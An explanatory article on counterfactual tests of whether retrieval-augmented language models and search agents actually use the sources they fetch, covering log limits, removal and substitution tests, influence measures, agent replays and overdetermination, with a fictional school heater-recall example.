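# Do language models use the information they retrieve? What counterfactual tests show

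## What is the difference between retrieving information and using it?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. During training it learns many facts, which it can then state without looking anything up. Researchers call these facts its parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge stops growing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what parametric knowledge leaves out.

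In retrieval, software fetches text or data from outside the model while the model works on a request. The material can come from a source such as a search engine, a web page, a company's document store or a database. The software then adds it to the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes its answer, including the user's question and any standing instructions.

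When a model retrieves sources and then gives an answer, people tend to say that it "used" them. That can mean at least four different things, some much easier to observe than others.

### How a model with search produces an answer

In the simplest systems, the designer fixes the steps. Every question triggers one search, the best-matching passages go into the context, and the model writes an answer. Tang and colleagues contrast this with agentic retrieval, in which the model chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

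To search, the model writes a request as text in a set format. The harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the context. A result usually consists of a title, an address and a snippet, which is a few lines taken from the page. The model then continues from this longer context. It may write another query, or it may ask to open one of the pages, whose text the harness then fetches and adds to the context. The run ends when the model writes an answer instead of a request.

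How many times a model searches depends on the question. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for search with its Claude models, Claude typically runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more to compare several things. The same page says that Claude searches for prices, recent news and details of companies or products that may have changed, and answers directly when the question concerns established facts or basic science. According to OpenAI's documentation, its models also choose whether to search, except in one older interface. There the search model always retrieves before it replies, so a search in the log doesn't show that the question needed one.

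The model writes its answer a little at a time, and each piece depends on both the whole context and the model's parametric knowledge. Nothing in the procedure labels a word as coming from the web page or from training. The answer can follow either source when they disagree, and it looks the same whichever produced it when they agree. So a model can run a search, receive good results and then write exactly what it would have written without searching.

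### Four meanings of "the model used the source"

Suppose a school's purchasing manager asks an assistant to recommend a supplier of portable heaters for twelve classrooms. One of the assistant's ten search results is a safety regulator's notice that Tarnwick, a fictional firm, has recalled its H2 heater because the plug can overheat. The assistant recommends buying the H2 from Tarnwick. Did it use the notice?

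When a model searches for heaters to recommend, one of the ten results might be a recall notice. In the weakest sense, the model has used the notice because the search returned it. The same is true of the other nine results, including any that have nothing to do with heaters. A returned result may not even reach the model's context. With newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model can write code that filters the results before they enter the context. A filter that kept only prices and delivery times would remove the recall, and the model would write its recommendation without seeing it.

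"Used" can also mean that the assistant opened the page. This is a stronger sense of the word, since many runs stop at the list of results. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, show a run in which the search returned 18 results and the model opened none. But an assistant that opens a page may not receive all of it. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured what commercial AI search services do with the pages they fetch. They put unguessable codes in test pages on their own servers and asked each service to report the codes. A service that returned the right code must have received that part of the page, because it could not have learned the code in training.

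The service from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, read only the first 0.5 megabytes of a page. None of the services read text that appears only after the page runs JavaScript, the code many sites use to load their content. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI services also answered from stored copies, which could be half an hour to more than a day out of date. If the regulator's site loads its table of affected serial numbers through JavaScript, the assistant could open the recall notice and still have no serial numbers in its context.

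An assistant has access to information once it has reached the context, by whatever route. A search snippet can be enough. If the snippet reads "Tarnwick recalls H2 heater over fire risk", the assistant has access to the essential fact without opening the page.

A more demanding sense is that the model can state the information when someone asks. Suppose the purchasing manager, with the same material still in the context, asks whether Tarnwick has recalled any heaters, and the assistant correctly gives the model and the fault. Researchers put recall questions like this one to a model separately from the main task, to show that it can find the fact. (Asking again with the notice removed would rule out the possibility that the model remembered the recall from training.)

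A recall question names the item it asks about, so it directs the model to the notice, which the original request for a supplier did not do. Liu and Liu (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own measurements in *Reading Is Not Using*, a study of how models handle company filings. Their questions show that a model can retrieve an item when the question names it, but not that the model would notice the item unprompted.

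Finally, "used" can mean that the information changed the answer. We can check this by removing the notice from the context, keeping everything else the same, and asking for a recommendation again. If the assistant now recommends the H2 more strongly, drops a warning it gave before, or switches supplier, the notice influenced the answer. If it recommends the H2 in the same terms as before, the notice made no difference to the advice, even though the search returned it and the assistant opened it and could recite it on request. This comparison is a counterfactual test, and influence is the sense of "use" that it can measure.

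Information does not have to meet these four meanings in order. A snippet can change a recommendation even if the model never opens the page behind it. A passage could also, in principle, shift a judgment that the model cannot trace back to it, which is one reason Liu and Liu define influence without reference to what the model can say about the passage.

### What a retrieval log records

A retrieval log is the record of the queries, results, opened pages and tool outputs in one run. OpenAI's tool reports three kinds of action: a search, the opening of a page and a search for text within a page. Developers can also request a list of sources, which often includes more pages than the answer cites. OpenAI describes these sources as the addresses the model "consulted" when forming its response, but the list establishes only that the tool retrieved them.

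OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of software activity, has fields for the text of the query and for the retrieved documents, each with an identifier and a score. The score rates how well a document fits the query, and the search system assigns it before the model starts writing its answer. In the heater case, the recall notice might have a score of 0.95, which someone skimming the log could mistake for a measure of how much the notice influenced the recommendation.

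Many logs record less than this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that queries a database and logs that the call took place, but not the query or the data returned. Someone auditing the heater purchase from such a log could not tell whether the recall notice was among the results. In Anthropic's sample output, the developer can see each result's title, address and date, and any passage the answer cites, but the result's full content is encrypted.

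A good log records what the search returned and what the assistant opened. A very good one also preserves the text that entered the context, which proves access. A log shows whether the model can state the information only if someone asked it to. Even a perfect log of a single run can't show whether the information influenced the output, because influence is a difference between two runs.

### Why the log cannot tell judgment from neglect

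In the school example, two assistants could produce the same log. In both cases, the full notice covers only heaters made before March 2025, and Tarnwick has since changed the plug. The H2 is also the cheapest heater that meets the school's requirements.

For one assistant, the recall counts against the H2, the new plug largely removes that concern, and the price then decides the recommendation. The other assistant's recommendation is based on the price table and some favourable reviews, and the recall notice in its context has no effect. Most people would call the first recommendation a considered judgment and the second one neglect, but both logs contain the same query, ten results, opened page and final advice.

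The two assistants differ in how they would respond to a different notice. If the notice extended the recall to every H2 ever sold, the first would recommend another heater and the second would still recommend the H2. A log of the original run could not show this, because nobody ran the assistants with the altered notice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through AI agents, describes the same limit on audits. Without replay, a record can support attribution and a reconstruction of events, but not counterfactual claims about causes.

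A citation in the answer does not show that the model used the source. As Tang and colleagues point out, the model may be citing a source for something it already knew. In Anthropic's sample output, for example, Claude searches for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, receives a Wikipedia page, and gives the date with a citation to that page. Shannon is famous enough that a current model could very probably have given the date from training, so the sample would look the same whether or not Claude used the page.

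Liu and Liu describe a user who watches a model quote, word for word, a covenant threshold (a financial limit that a borrower has agreed with its lender) from a hundred-page filing. The quote is direct evidence that the model found the threshold, but the user also reasonably infers that the investment advice that follows reflects it. Similarly, someone who relies on an assistant's product recommendation may skip checking the product's safety record because they saw the assistant open the recall notice. If the notice had no influence on the recommendation, nobody has checked the safety record. An auditor can use the assistant's log to certify that it opened the notice, but not to show that a worse notice would have stopped the purchase.

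### The same distinction in research on human investors

Accounting researchers distinguished retrieving information from using it well before language models could search the web, while studying why share prices do not instantly reflect everything that companies publish. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) divides an investor's work into three steps: learning that a disclosure exists (awareness), getting the report and extracting the relevant figure (acquisition), and working out what the figure implies for the firm's value (integration). An investor who downloads a database of company accounts has completed acquisition but has not yet worked out what any of the companies is worth.

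In the heater example, acquisition means getting the fault and the affected models out of the recall notice, and integration means using them to decide which heater to buy. Blankespoor and colleagues admit that the steps can be hard to separate. They distinguish them partly because the remedies differ: making disclosures easier to obtain helps with awareness and acquisition but does little for integration. Blankespoor and deHaan (2025), in *Information processing costs*, still present awareness, acquisition and integration as the fundamental steps of processing information.

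Experimental evidence also suggests that people can have a figure and give it no weight. Maines and McDaniel (2000), in *Effects of Comprehensive-Income Characteristics on Nonprofessional Investors' Judgments*, used an American accounting rule that let companies report comprehensive income, a broad measure of profit, in either of two financial statements. They gave nonprofessional investors information about how much the measure fluctuated. The investors' judgments of the company and its managers reflected those fluctuations only when the information appeared in a statement devoted to comprehensive income, not when it appeared in the statement of stockholders' equity. The results suggest that the investors acquired the information in both formats, but that the format affected how heavily they weighted it.

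Liu and Liu apply the distinction to language models, and call the difference between what a model can retrieve from a document and what affects its judgment the retrieval-integration gap. They treat the likeness to human investors as an analogy and don't claim that people and models share a mechanism. Their question comes from the accounting framework. A model can pick a single amount out of an annual report in seconds, so acquisition has become very easy, but integration may not have. They expect a gap because computer science researchers have found that models reason less accurately as their inputs grow longer, even when the added text is irrelevant. Liu and Liu argue that a model has to carry a fact from where it read it to where it forms a judgment, and that unrelated text competes for the limited capacity to do this.

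## How does a counterfactual test measure use?

The log of one run cannot show influence, but a company that operates an assistant has logs of millions of runs. The search will have returned the heater recall in some runs and missed it in others. The company could compare the recommendations in the two groups, which seems like an easier alternative to an experiment.

One problem is that runs with the recall notice differ in other ways from runs without it. A buyer who mentions safety is more likely to trigger a search that finds the recall, and also more likely to get cautious advice whatever the search finds. Statisticians can sometimes correct for such differences, but not if the retriever (the software that chooses what to fetch) never returns the notice, because then there are no runs with the notice to compare.

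Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, analysed this problem in assistants with long-term memory. Such an assistant keeps hundreds of notes from earlier conversations, and the retriever puts a handful of them into the context for each new question. Several recent systems estimate from past runs how much each note helped, and use the estimates to decide which notes to keep. Behnam and Wang prove that, for a given question, the value of keeping a note is a product:

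value of keeping the note = (probability that the retriever fetches it) × (change in the result when it is in the context)

If the probability of retrieving a note is zero, so is the product, even if the note contains the answer. More logs from the same retriever do not help, because the note is missing from all of them. An estimate near zero can therefore mean either that the note is useless or that no run ever tested it. The retriever never fetched 54% of the notes that the questions required on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo, two benchmarks of long conversations.

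One question in LongMemEval asks which streaming service the user started using most recently. The answer is Disney+, and a note that mentions the user's free trial ranked 23rd of 458 in similarity to the question, while the context had room for only six notes. Behnam and Wang ran the question 90 times, dropping notes from the store at random each time. The Disney+ note never reached the context, so its estimated value was exactly zero, and these runs gave no information about its effect. In another 90 trials, they forced randomly chosen notes into the context. The Disney+ note was included six times, and its estimated effect was +0.70 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. The standard error was 0.33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

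The opposite problem occurred with a note about newborn twins, which was needed to answer another question. It ranked third of 494 and appeared in essentially every run, so there were no runs without it to compare. Measuring influence therefore requires changing what the model receives.

### Five ways to change what the model receives

The most obvious change is to remove the information, as in the test that deletes the school's recall notice. But this also shortens the context and leaves nine results instead of ten. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) avoids removing steps from an agent's run for a similar reason. Removal can put the system in an unusual situation, which may itself change the system's behaviour.

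Replacing the notice with neutral text of the same length preserves the layout of the input. The tester also has to find any other copies of the information. When Liu and Liu replaced real disclosures in company filings, they also removed from both versions every other passage that repeated the distinctive amounts. A news story about the heater recall, two results further down, would likewise have to be removed from both versions.

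A tester can also contradict the information, for instance by rewriting the notice so that it covers every H2 sold. Each source then supports a different answer, so if the model repeats the altered fact, it very probably got it from the context. But a model may have good reason to discount a page that conflicts with the rest of its information.

A counterfactual test can add information as well as remove it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests two kinds of insertion. In one, the researchers put the page with the answer at the top of the agent's first search results, with its usual title and preview, so the agent still had to choose to open it. In the other, they put a decisive or a neutral passage directly into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the context. If an agent fails when the page is listed but succeeds when given the decisive passage,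 its problem was finding or opening the page rather than using the information.

Finally, a tester can block every document that supports the answer while leaving the search tool working. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) removed from each search all passages from the articles containing the answer, about 30 per question, and any other passage that included the answer. A correct answer then had to come from the model's parametric knowledge.

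An agent that can search but can't retrieve the supporting documents may do much worse than it would closed-book, with no search tool. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), six models answered an average of 26.1% of hard browsing questions closed-book, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. With search switched on and the supporting documents blocked, the average was 6.2%. The models could still retrieve irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which resemble the right documents but don't support the answer, and these may have led them away from answers they knew. A blocking test can therefore understate what a model knows, so it needs a closed-book run for comparison.

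### The entity-substitution tests of 2021

Much of this method comes from question-answering research done before chat assistants were common. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced that answer with a different one. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. A model that replied "Germany" was ignoring the passage.

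They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model reads 100 altered passages and gives the original answer 30 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 20 times. The ratio is 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or 0.375. It leaves out the 20 other answers, even though the edit changed those too. This omission mattered in the experiments, where the altered passages often produced an answer that matched neither version.

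The researchers trained versions of T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a single passage. One version, trained on news questions, gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. That result is weak evidence about current assistants, but the experiments included some of the controls that later tests rely on. The researchers swapped some answers for harmless aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", to see how much an edit disturbed the model when the facts stayed the same. They also had people grade the edited text. When the substitute was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, the graders found 84% of the passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

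Later work dealt with some of the weaknesses. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models several passages and altered some or all of them. When only some were altered, the models tended to favour the original answer. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes entity substitution as the most popular way to test conflicting knowledge, but warns that it can make a passage ungrammatical, which can itself lower performance. *MemoReason* (2026) uses a version of this method, replacing familiar entities with fictitious ones throughout a document while keeping its structure, the question and the reasoning steps the same.

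### A graded measure

Counting original and substitute answers works for questions with a short factual answer. An investment judgment or a product recommendation can shift by degrees, and a test that records only the final choice will miss most of the movement. Liu and Liu therefore measure use as a difference between numbers:

Use = Decision(target) − [Decision(N₁) + Decision(N₂) + Decision(N₃) + Decision(N₄) + Decision(N₅)] ÷ 5

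The target is the document that contains the information. N₁ to N₅ are versions of the same document, each with a different neutral paragraph of the same length in place of the information. "Decision" is the model's judgment expressed as a number. For models whose internals they could inspect, Liu and Liu measured the propensity to recommend selling rather than buying using the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. For commercial models, they asked for the probability that the company would default within twelve months.

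Suppose we ask the school's assistant to rate the H2 heater from 0 to 100, and it gives 58 with the recall notice in the context. When we replace the notice with each of five neutral paragraphs in turn, the ratings are 71, 69, 74, 70 and 71, averaging 71. Use is 58 − 71 = −13, so the notice lowered the rating by 13 points.

The five ratings differ, even though none of the neutral paragraphs has anything to do with heaters, because any text added to the context can change the output slightly. Using only the third paragraph would have given an effect of −16, and using only the second would have given −11. Averaging over all five makes the result depend less on which paragraphs we chose.

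Liu and Liu also test how large an effect has to be before we should believe it, since averaging doesn't show this. They insert ten more irrelevant paragraphs, one at a time, where the target would go, and measure the shift in the rating each time. The range of these shifts is the noise floor. Suppose ten paragraphs about parking permits, library hours and so on produce ratings between 69 and 74, or shifts of −2 to +3. The recall notice's shift of −13 is far outside that range. If the rating with the notice had been 69, its shift would have been −2, no larger than the shift from a paragraph about parking.

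Ten irrelevant paragraphs make a weak test for a single case, because a notice with no real effect would still have about one chance in eleven of lowering the rating more than all ten. Liu and Liu get a stronger test by pooling twelve companies. They repeatedly draw one irrelevant paragraph per company, average the twelve effects, and count how often that average is at least as large as the average effect of the real disclosures.

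### A yes-or-no rule

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use a rule for short-answer questions that classifies each piece of information as "influential", "non-influential" or "unscored". The information has to state or argue for a known answer. They ask the model the question once with the information, then four times without it, and count how many of those four answers match the one the information supports.

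The information is influential if the model gave the supported answer with the information present and in at most one of the four reruns without it. The information is non-influential if the model gave that answer in at least three reruns, or did not give it with the information present. Otherwise, the model gave the answer in exactly two reruns, and the case is unscored.

Suppose one of the school's search results is an article that names another fictional heater, the Ostrel C4, as the best for classrooms.

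| Recommendation with the article | Four reruns without it | Matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | H2, H2, C4, H2 | 1 | Influential |
| C4 | C4, C4, H2, C4 | 3 | Non-influential |
| C4 | C4, H2, H2, C4 | 2 | Unscored |
| H2 | Any | Any | Non-influential |

Four reruns are enough when a model answers consistently without the article. If it would recommend the C4 only one time in ten without the article, there is a 95% chance that at most one of the four reruns will match. If it would recommend the C4 half the time, the label is close to random, with a 31% chance of at most one match, a 38% chance of exactly two, and a 31% chance of three or more. Leaving out the cases with two matches removes only some of these doubtful labels. Still, the labels seem reasonable in practice. Annotators examined 100 cases in which a trained model's account of what it had relied on disagreed with the label,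 and they questioned the label in only eight.

The last row of the table is more of a problem. An article praising the C4 might fall short of the assistant's standards of evidence and lead it to warn against the C4 when it would otherwise have recommended it. The rule classifies this article as non-influential because the final answer doesn't match it, even though the article changed the answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the rule measures dependence rather than what happens inside the model. Information that merely confirms an answer the model would have given anyway also counts as non-influential, a difficulty discussed in the next section.

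The two measures suit different kinds of information. A recall notice gives a reason against one heater without naming another, so there is no supported answer to check for with the yes-or-no rule, but the graded measure can detect a 13-point fall. The yes-or-no rule is more convenient when a passage plainly says "the answer is X".

### Repeated runs and separate recall questions

A difference between two answers may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Developers can often reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, but this doesn't eliminate it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) points out that commercial services give varying results even at temperature zero, because the rounding of numbers depends on how the provider's computers group requests. Some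 leading models don't let developers set a temperature at all. Shah's solution is to run each version several times and compare the spread of outcomes. Liu and Liu could avoid repeated sampling in much of their work because they read probabilities directly and kept the hardware and software fixed.

The recall question has to go in a separate call, because it points the model to the notice and would affect any later recommendation in the same conversation. Liu and Liu also ask it after removing the disclosure. A correct answer then can show that the tester missed a copy or that the model remembers the fact from training.

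These tests require many runs. The graded measure takes 16 runs for one fact in one document, not counting any recall questions. The yes-or-no rule takes 40 reruns to test ten search results.

### What the comparison is with

A counterfactual test compares the real input with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can change the result. The clearest evidence comes from Ding (2027), *Do Search-Augmented Recommenders Use the Latest Search Episode?*, a study of systems that rank items in a feed. These are trained ranking models, not chat assistants, but the method applies to both.

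Ding tested how much a user's past searches helped one such system, UniSAR, rank the item the user went on to choose. The score was reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the chosen item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Ding changed only the searches, keeping the candidates, the rest of the user's history and the trained model fixed. In one version, Ding replaced every search with a neutral placeholder. In another, Ding replaced them with real searches that matched the originals in category and in features such as length and frequency.

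Ding applied both changes to the same 66,139 cases, using three copies of the system that differed only in their random training seed. The original searches improved the average reciprocal rank by 0.0054, 0.0020 and 0.0032 compared with the placeholder. They lowered it by 0.0012, 0.0008 and 0.0004 compared with the matched searches, though only the first drop was clearly different from zero. All these effects are small relative to the average reciprocal rank, which was about 0.34. Still, someone who had tried only the placeholder would have concluded that the user's own searches helped, even though they showed no benefit over the matched searches.

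The matched searches still changed the chosen item's position in about 44% of cases. Slightly fewer than half of those changes were for the worse, so they nearly cancelled out. Because a system's output can change in response to information without improving, Ding recommends reporting both how often the ranking changed and how much the original input helped.

Ding suggests two possible reasons for the gap. A matched search may keep some of the useful information, such as the category, and a placeholder may disturb a model that has rarely seen one. Ding's test with artificial data, in which the latest search had a known effect on the right answer, supports the second possibility. When that effect was strong, masking the search lowered the reciprocal rank by about 0.05, as it should. When there was no effect, masking still raised it by 0.004 to 0.007. That test used different data and a different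 ranking model, so we can't subtract its numbers from the main results, but the disturbance was about as large as the benefit masking had seemed to reveal.

Training experiments in *IG-Search* (2026) support the same conclusion, though less directly. The method rewards a model for each search according to how much the results help compared with an alternative context. Models reached an average accuracy of 0.430 when trained with random documents as the alternative, 0.414 with the least relevant results for the same query, and 0.403 with an empty context. *IG-Search* attributes the poor result for the empty context to the difference in length.

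In the heater test, we could replace the recall notice with a paragraph about parking or with a recall notice for a toaster. Suppose the H2's rating is 58 with the real notice, 71 with the parking paragraph and 59 with the toaster recall. The real notice then has an effect of −13 compared with the parking paragraph and −1 compared with the toaster recall. Both figures are correct, because the notice lowered the rating but almost any recall notice would have done the same. The school wants an assistant that responds to what the notice says about the H2, and the toaster comparison is the one that tests for this.

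### Agents that search more than once

When an agent searches several times, a document can also matter by changing the next query. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage saying that Linda Lingle held the office from 2002 to 2010. The passage didn't mention a party, so a model given only the question and this passage could not have answered. But it gave the agent a name to search for, and the next search found the party.

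Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured this kind of influence by replaying an agent's runs on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search up to four times and saw up to ten passages each time. For every passage it had seen, the researchers went back to the step where it appeared, deleted the passage, kept everything before that step unchanged, and let the agent continue. After dropping runs with only one search, they had 23,322 comparisons between an original run and an altered one.

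They scored three changes: how much worse the final answer became, how much worse the next query was at finding the relevant passages, and how many extra turns the agent took. They rescaled each change to run from 0 to 1, based on its range in the data, and added the three. A passage whose deletion changes nothing scores 1.4. If deleting the Lingle passage turns a perfect answer into a wrong one, lowers the next query's score from 0.6 to 0.2, and adds one turn, the rescaled values are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 2.3.

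The researchers compared this score with a conventional measure of usefulness, which is how much a model's answer improves when it receives only the passage and the question. The two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. About 36% of the passages scored above 1.4 but did not help a model that read them alone. The paper calls these bridge documents.

That 36% is less impressive than it sounds, as the researchers explain. Only 3.3% of passages improved the isolated reader's answer, and 36.9% scored above 1.4. If the two measures were independent, we would expect 35.6% of passages to be bridge documents, almost exactly the share they found. The isolated reader was also very weak. A different conventional measure, based on search-engine relevance scores, gave a share of 27%, but that calculation left out the 59% of cases in which two relevance scores disagreed.

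The averages over all passages are another reason for caution. Deleting a passage made the answer slightly better (by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), made the next query slightly better (by 0.05), and lengthened the run by 0.13 turns. This is roughly what we would expect if a deletion often just sent the agent down a different path, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The researchers compared each altered run with the original but did not replay unaltered runs to measure how much the results vary by chance, so we don't know how many of the bridge documents actually helped the agent progress.

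Their evidence about the mechanism is stronger. Names that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the Lingle example, although the researchers could not show that these names came mainly from bridge documents. All the results come from one agent, built on a seven-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

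### A noise floor for replays

*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, includes the missing control, which is an unaltered replay. It restores the agent's environment to an earlier step, substitutes a different action, and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. Subtracting the success rate of the unaltered replays from that of the altered ones removes the effects of the restart itself and of lucky runs. To test a retrieved document this way, we would replay the step both with and without the document.

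Even a good restoration can differ from the live run, for example if a website has changed. This is one reason researchers often replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises the lack of a reported comparison between live and restored runs for Shah's replay system, and notes that the system was validated on only two artificial examples.

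Another difficulty is that rerunning one step also reruns every step after it. Shah shows that an early step with no bearing on the outcome can seem to matter, because restarting there gives the agent another chance to change a later, decisive choice. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a rerun still changes the outcome. This is where the agent committed to its choice, which may be well after it read the document that influenced that choice.

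Mahale instead keeps the random element in the later steps the same in both versions, so that a step with no connection to the outcome gets an effect of exactly zero. But a step that does matter can also get exactly zero, if its direct and indirect effects cancel. In Mahale's artificial example, half of the outcome comes directly from a retrieval step and half from a later tool call. The tool call usually copies the retrieval's value, but in one run in ten it does the reverse. Suppose that in one of those runs the retrieval is 1 and the tool call is 0, so the outcome is 0.5. If we change the retrieval to 0, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. If we make the same change but hold the tool call at 0, the outcome falls to 0.

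## If the answer does not change, was the information ignored?

Suppose we delete the recall notice from the school assistant's context, and it recommends the H2 heater in the same terms as before. It is tempting to conclude that the assistant ignored the notice. Written out, the argument is:

1. The notice was in the assistant's context.
2. Removing it left the recommendation unchanged.
3. Therefore, the assistant did not use the notice.

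A good log can establish the first premise, and a counterfactual test can establish the second. But the conclusion also requires the premise that if the assistant had used the notice, removing it would have changed the recommendation enough for the test to detect. People rarely state this premise, and it is often false.

Whether an unchanged answer means the information was ignored depends partly on what "used" means. Zhou and colleagues distinguish dependence, where the answer would have been different without the passage, from internal reliance, where the passage plays a part in producing the answer. Someone who works out 17 × 6 by hand, gets 102 and then checks it on a calculator has relied on the calculator to some extent, but would have said 102 anyway. In a removal test, which measures dependence, the calculator would count as unused.

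### Facts the model already knew

A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the assistant retrieves an encyclopedia page that names Canberra. If we delete the page and run the assistant again, it still answers Canberra. Deleting the page does not remove what the model learned in training, so the assistant may have taken the answer from the page in the first run and from its parametric knowledge in the second.

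The usual remedy is to test with facts newer than the training data. When Liu and Liu removed real disclosures from twenty company filings, they used only filings published after the models' training data ended. The fact also has to be hard to guess. An assistant with no information about the H2 recall might still warn that portable heaters can overheat, since this is true of them in general.

### Two sources that each suffice

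Now suppose the search returns both the recall notice and a news story about the recall, and the assistant recommends a different heater. If we delete either source, the other is enough to stop the assistant from recommending the H2. A test that removes one source at a time would therefore detect no influence from either, even though deleting both would make the assistant recommend the H2 again.

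Philosophers call this overdetermination, an old problem for theories that define causes by what would have happened without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the best known, which David Lewis published in 1973. In Lewis's account, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis recognised that this dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

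Lewis's standard example has two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second would have shot the dictator himself, but holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. The first assassin plainly caused the death, even though the dictator would have died without her. This is called preemption, in which one cause acts and thereby prevents a backup from acting. Lewis distinguished it from symmetrical overdetermination, in which both assassins shoot and neither interferes with the other. He thought that people have no clear judgment about what causes what in the symmetrical case, so he did not want to use it to test a theory.

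Having two documents in the same context looks like the symmetrical case. Preemption is more likely in an agent that searches in several steps. The agent might read the recall notice, stop searching and give its advice. Without the notice, it would have searched again, found the news story and given the same advice.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's method for handling preemption. Alice has bad credit, but a lender refuses her a loan because she is a woman and never checks her credit. If she had been a man, the lender would have run the check and refused the loan anyway. Halpern's method holds part of what actually happened fixed while changing the suspected cause. If we hold fixed that Alice failed no credit check and change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause.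 No choice of facts to hold fixed makes her credit a cause. To apply the method to the agent, we delete the notice and also keep the news story out of reach, since the agent did not see the story in the original run.

Real documents often give the same answer in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looks for repeated facts in two benchmarks that test models on long documents with charts and tables. One question asks what share of voters saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark lists only the chart on page 7 as the evidence.

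In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the listed evidence. The true share is probably nearer a third, because human reviewers found copies that the original annotation had missed. Among questions about financial reports, the share was 14 out of 26, so a test of investment advice that deletes one paragraph from a filing may leave the needed fact elsewhere in the document.

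Yuan and colleagues then measured how repetition affects a removal test. They gave four models six-page extracts that contained a fact and at least one copy of it, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. When they masked only the listed evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they masked every copy they knew of, 20% to 53% did. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed evidence was masked but became wrong when every known copy was. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers, but masking an equal area of random lines changed far fewer of them.

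Masking only the chart on page 7 shows that the chart was unnecessary, but the answer may still have depended on the document.

The remedy is to find all the sources of a fact and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found only about half of the pages with copies. Masking what it found still closed 78% of the gap between masking one source and masking all of them, in each of the three models they compared. Masking every block of text that contained the same key figure removed the answer at least as well, but covered three times the area. This method also deletes other information, because a figure such as "41%" can appear several times in a report with unrelated meanings.

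Removing both copies of the fact shows that the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model read. The results of masking one copy, the other or both would be the same whichever copy the model read.

### Effects that the final answer hides

In the graded test of the heater recall, the notice lowered the H2's rating from 71 to 58. If the assistant recommends any suitable heater that scores above 50, it would recommend the H2 with or without the notice, so a test that records only the recommendation would not detect the drop.

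Graded readouts can also make an effect look small when the answer is already close to certain. Suppose the probability that the assistant recommends the H2 falls from 99% to 97%. Evidence of the same strength would lower a probability of 50% to about 25%. For this reason, researchers often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an answer and the combined probability of all the others. On this scale, both falls are about 1.1.

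Information can even matter without moving the present estimate at all. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the content of a belief, meaning what it predicts now, from its weight, meaning how much new evidence it is worth. Consider a coin whose bias is unknown. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses gives the next toss this chance of landing heads:

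chance of heads = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After one head in two tosses, the estimated chance of another head is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. After twenty heads in forty tosses, it is 21 ÷ 42, also 50%, so a test that deleted the extra 38 tosses would find no effect. But suppose sixteen new tosses then produce twelve heads. An observer who had seen two tosses would raise the estimate to 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, while one who had seen forty would raise it only to 33 ÷ 58, or 57%.

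Researchers can detect this by giving both versions the same new evidence and comparing how much each answer changes. For instance, a second safety report on the H2 might leave its rating at 71 but make the rating fall less when a complaint is added.

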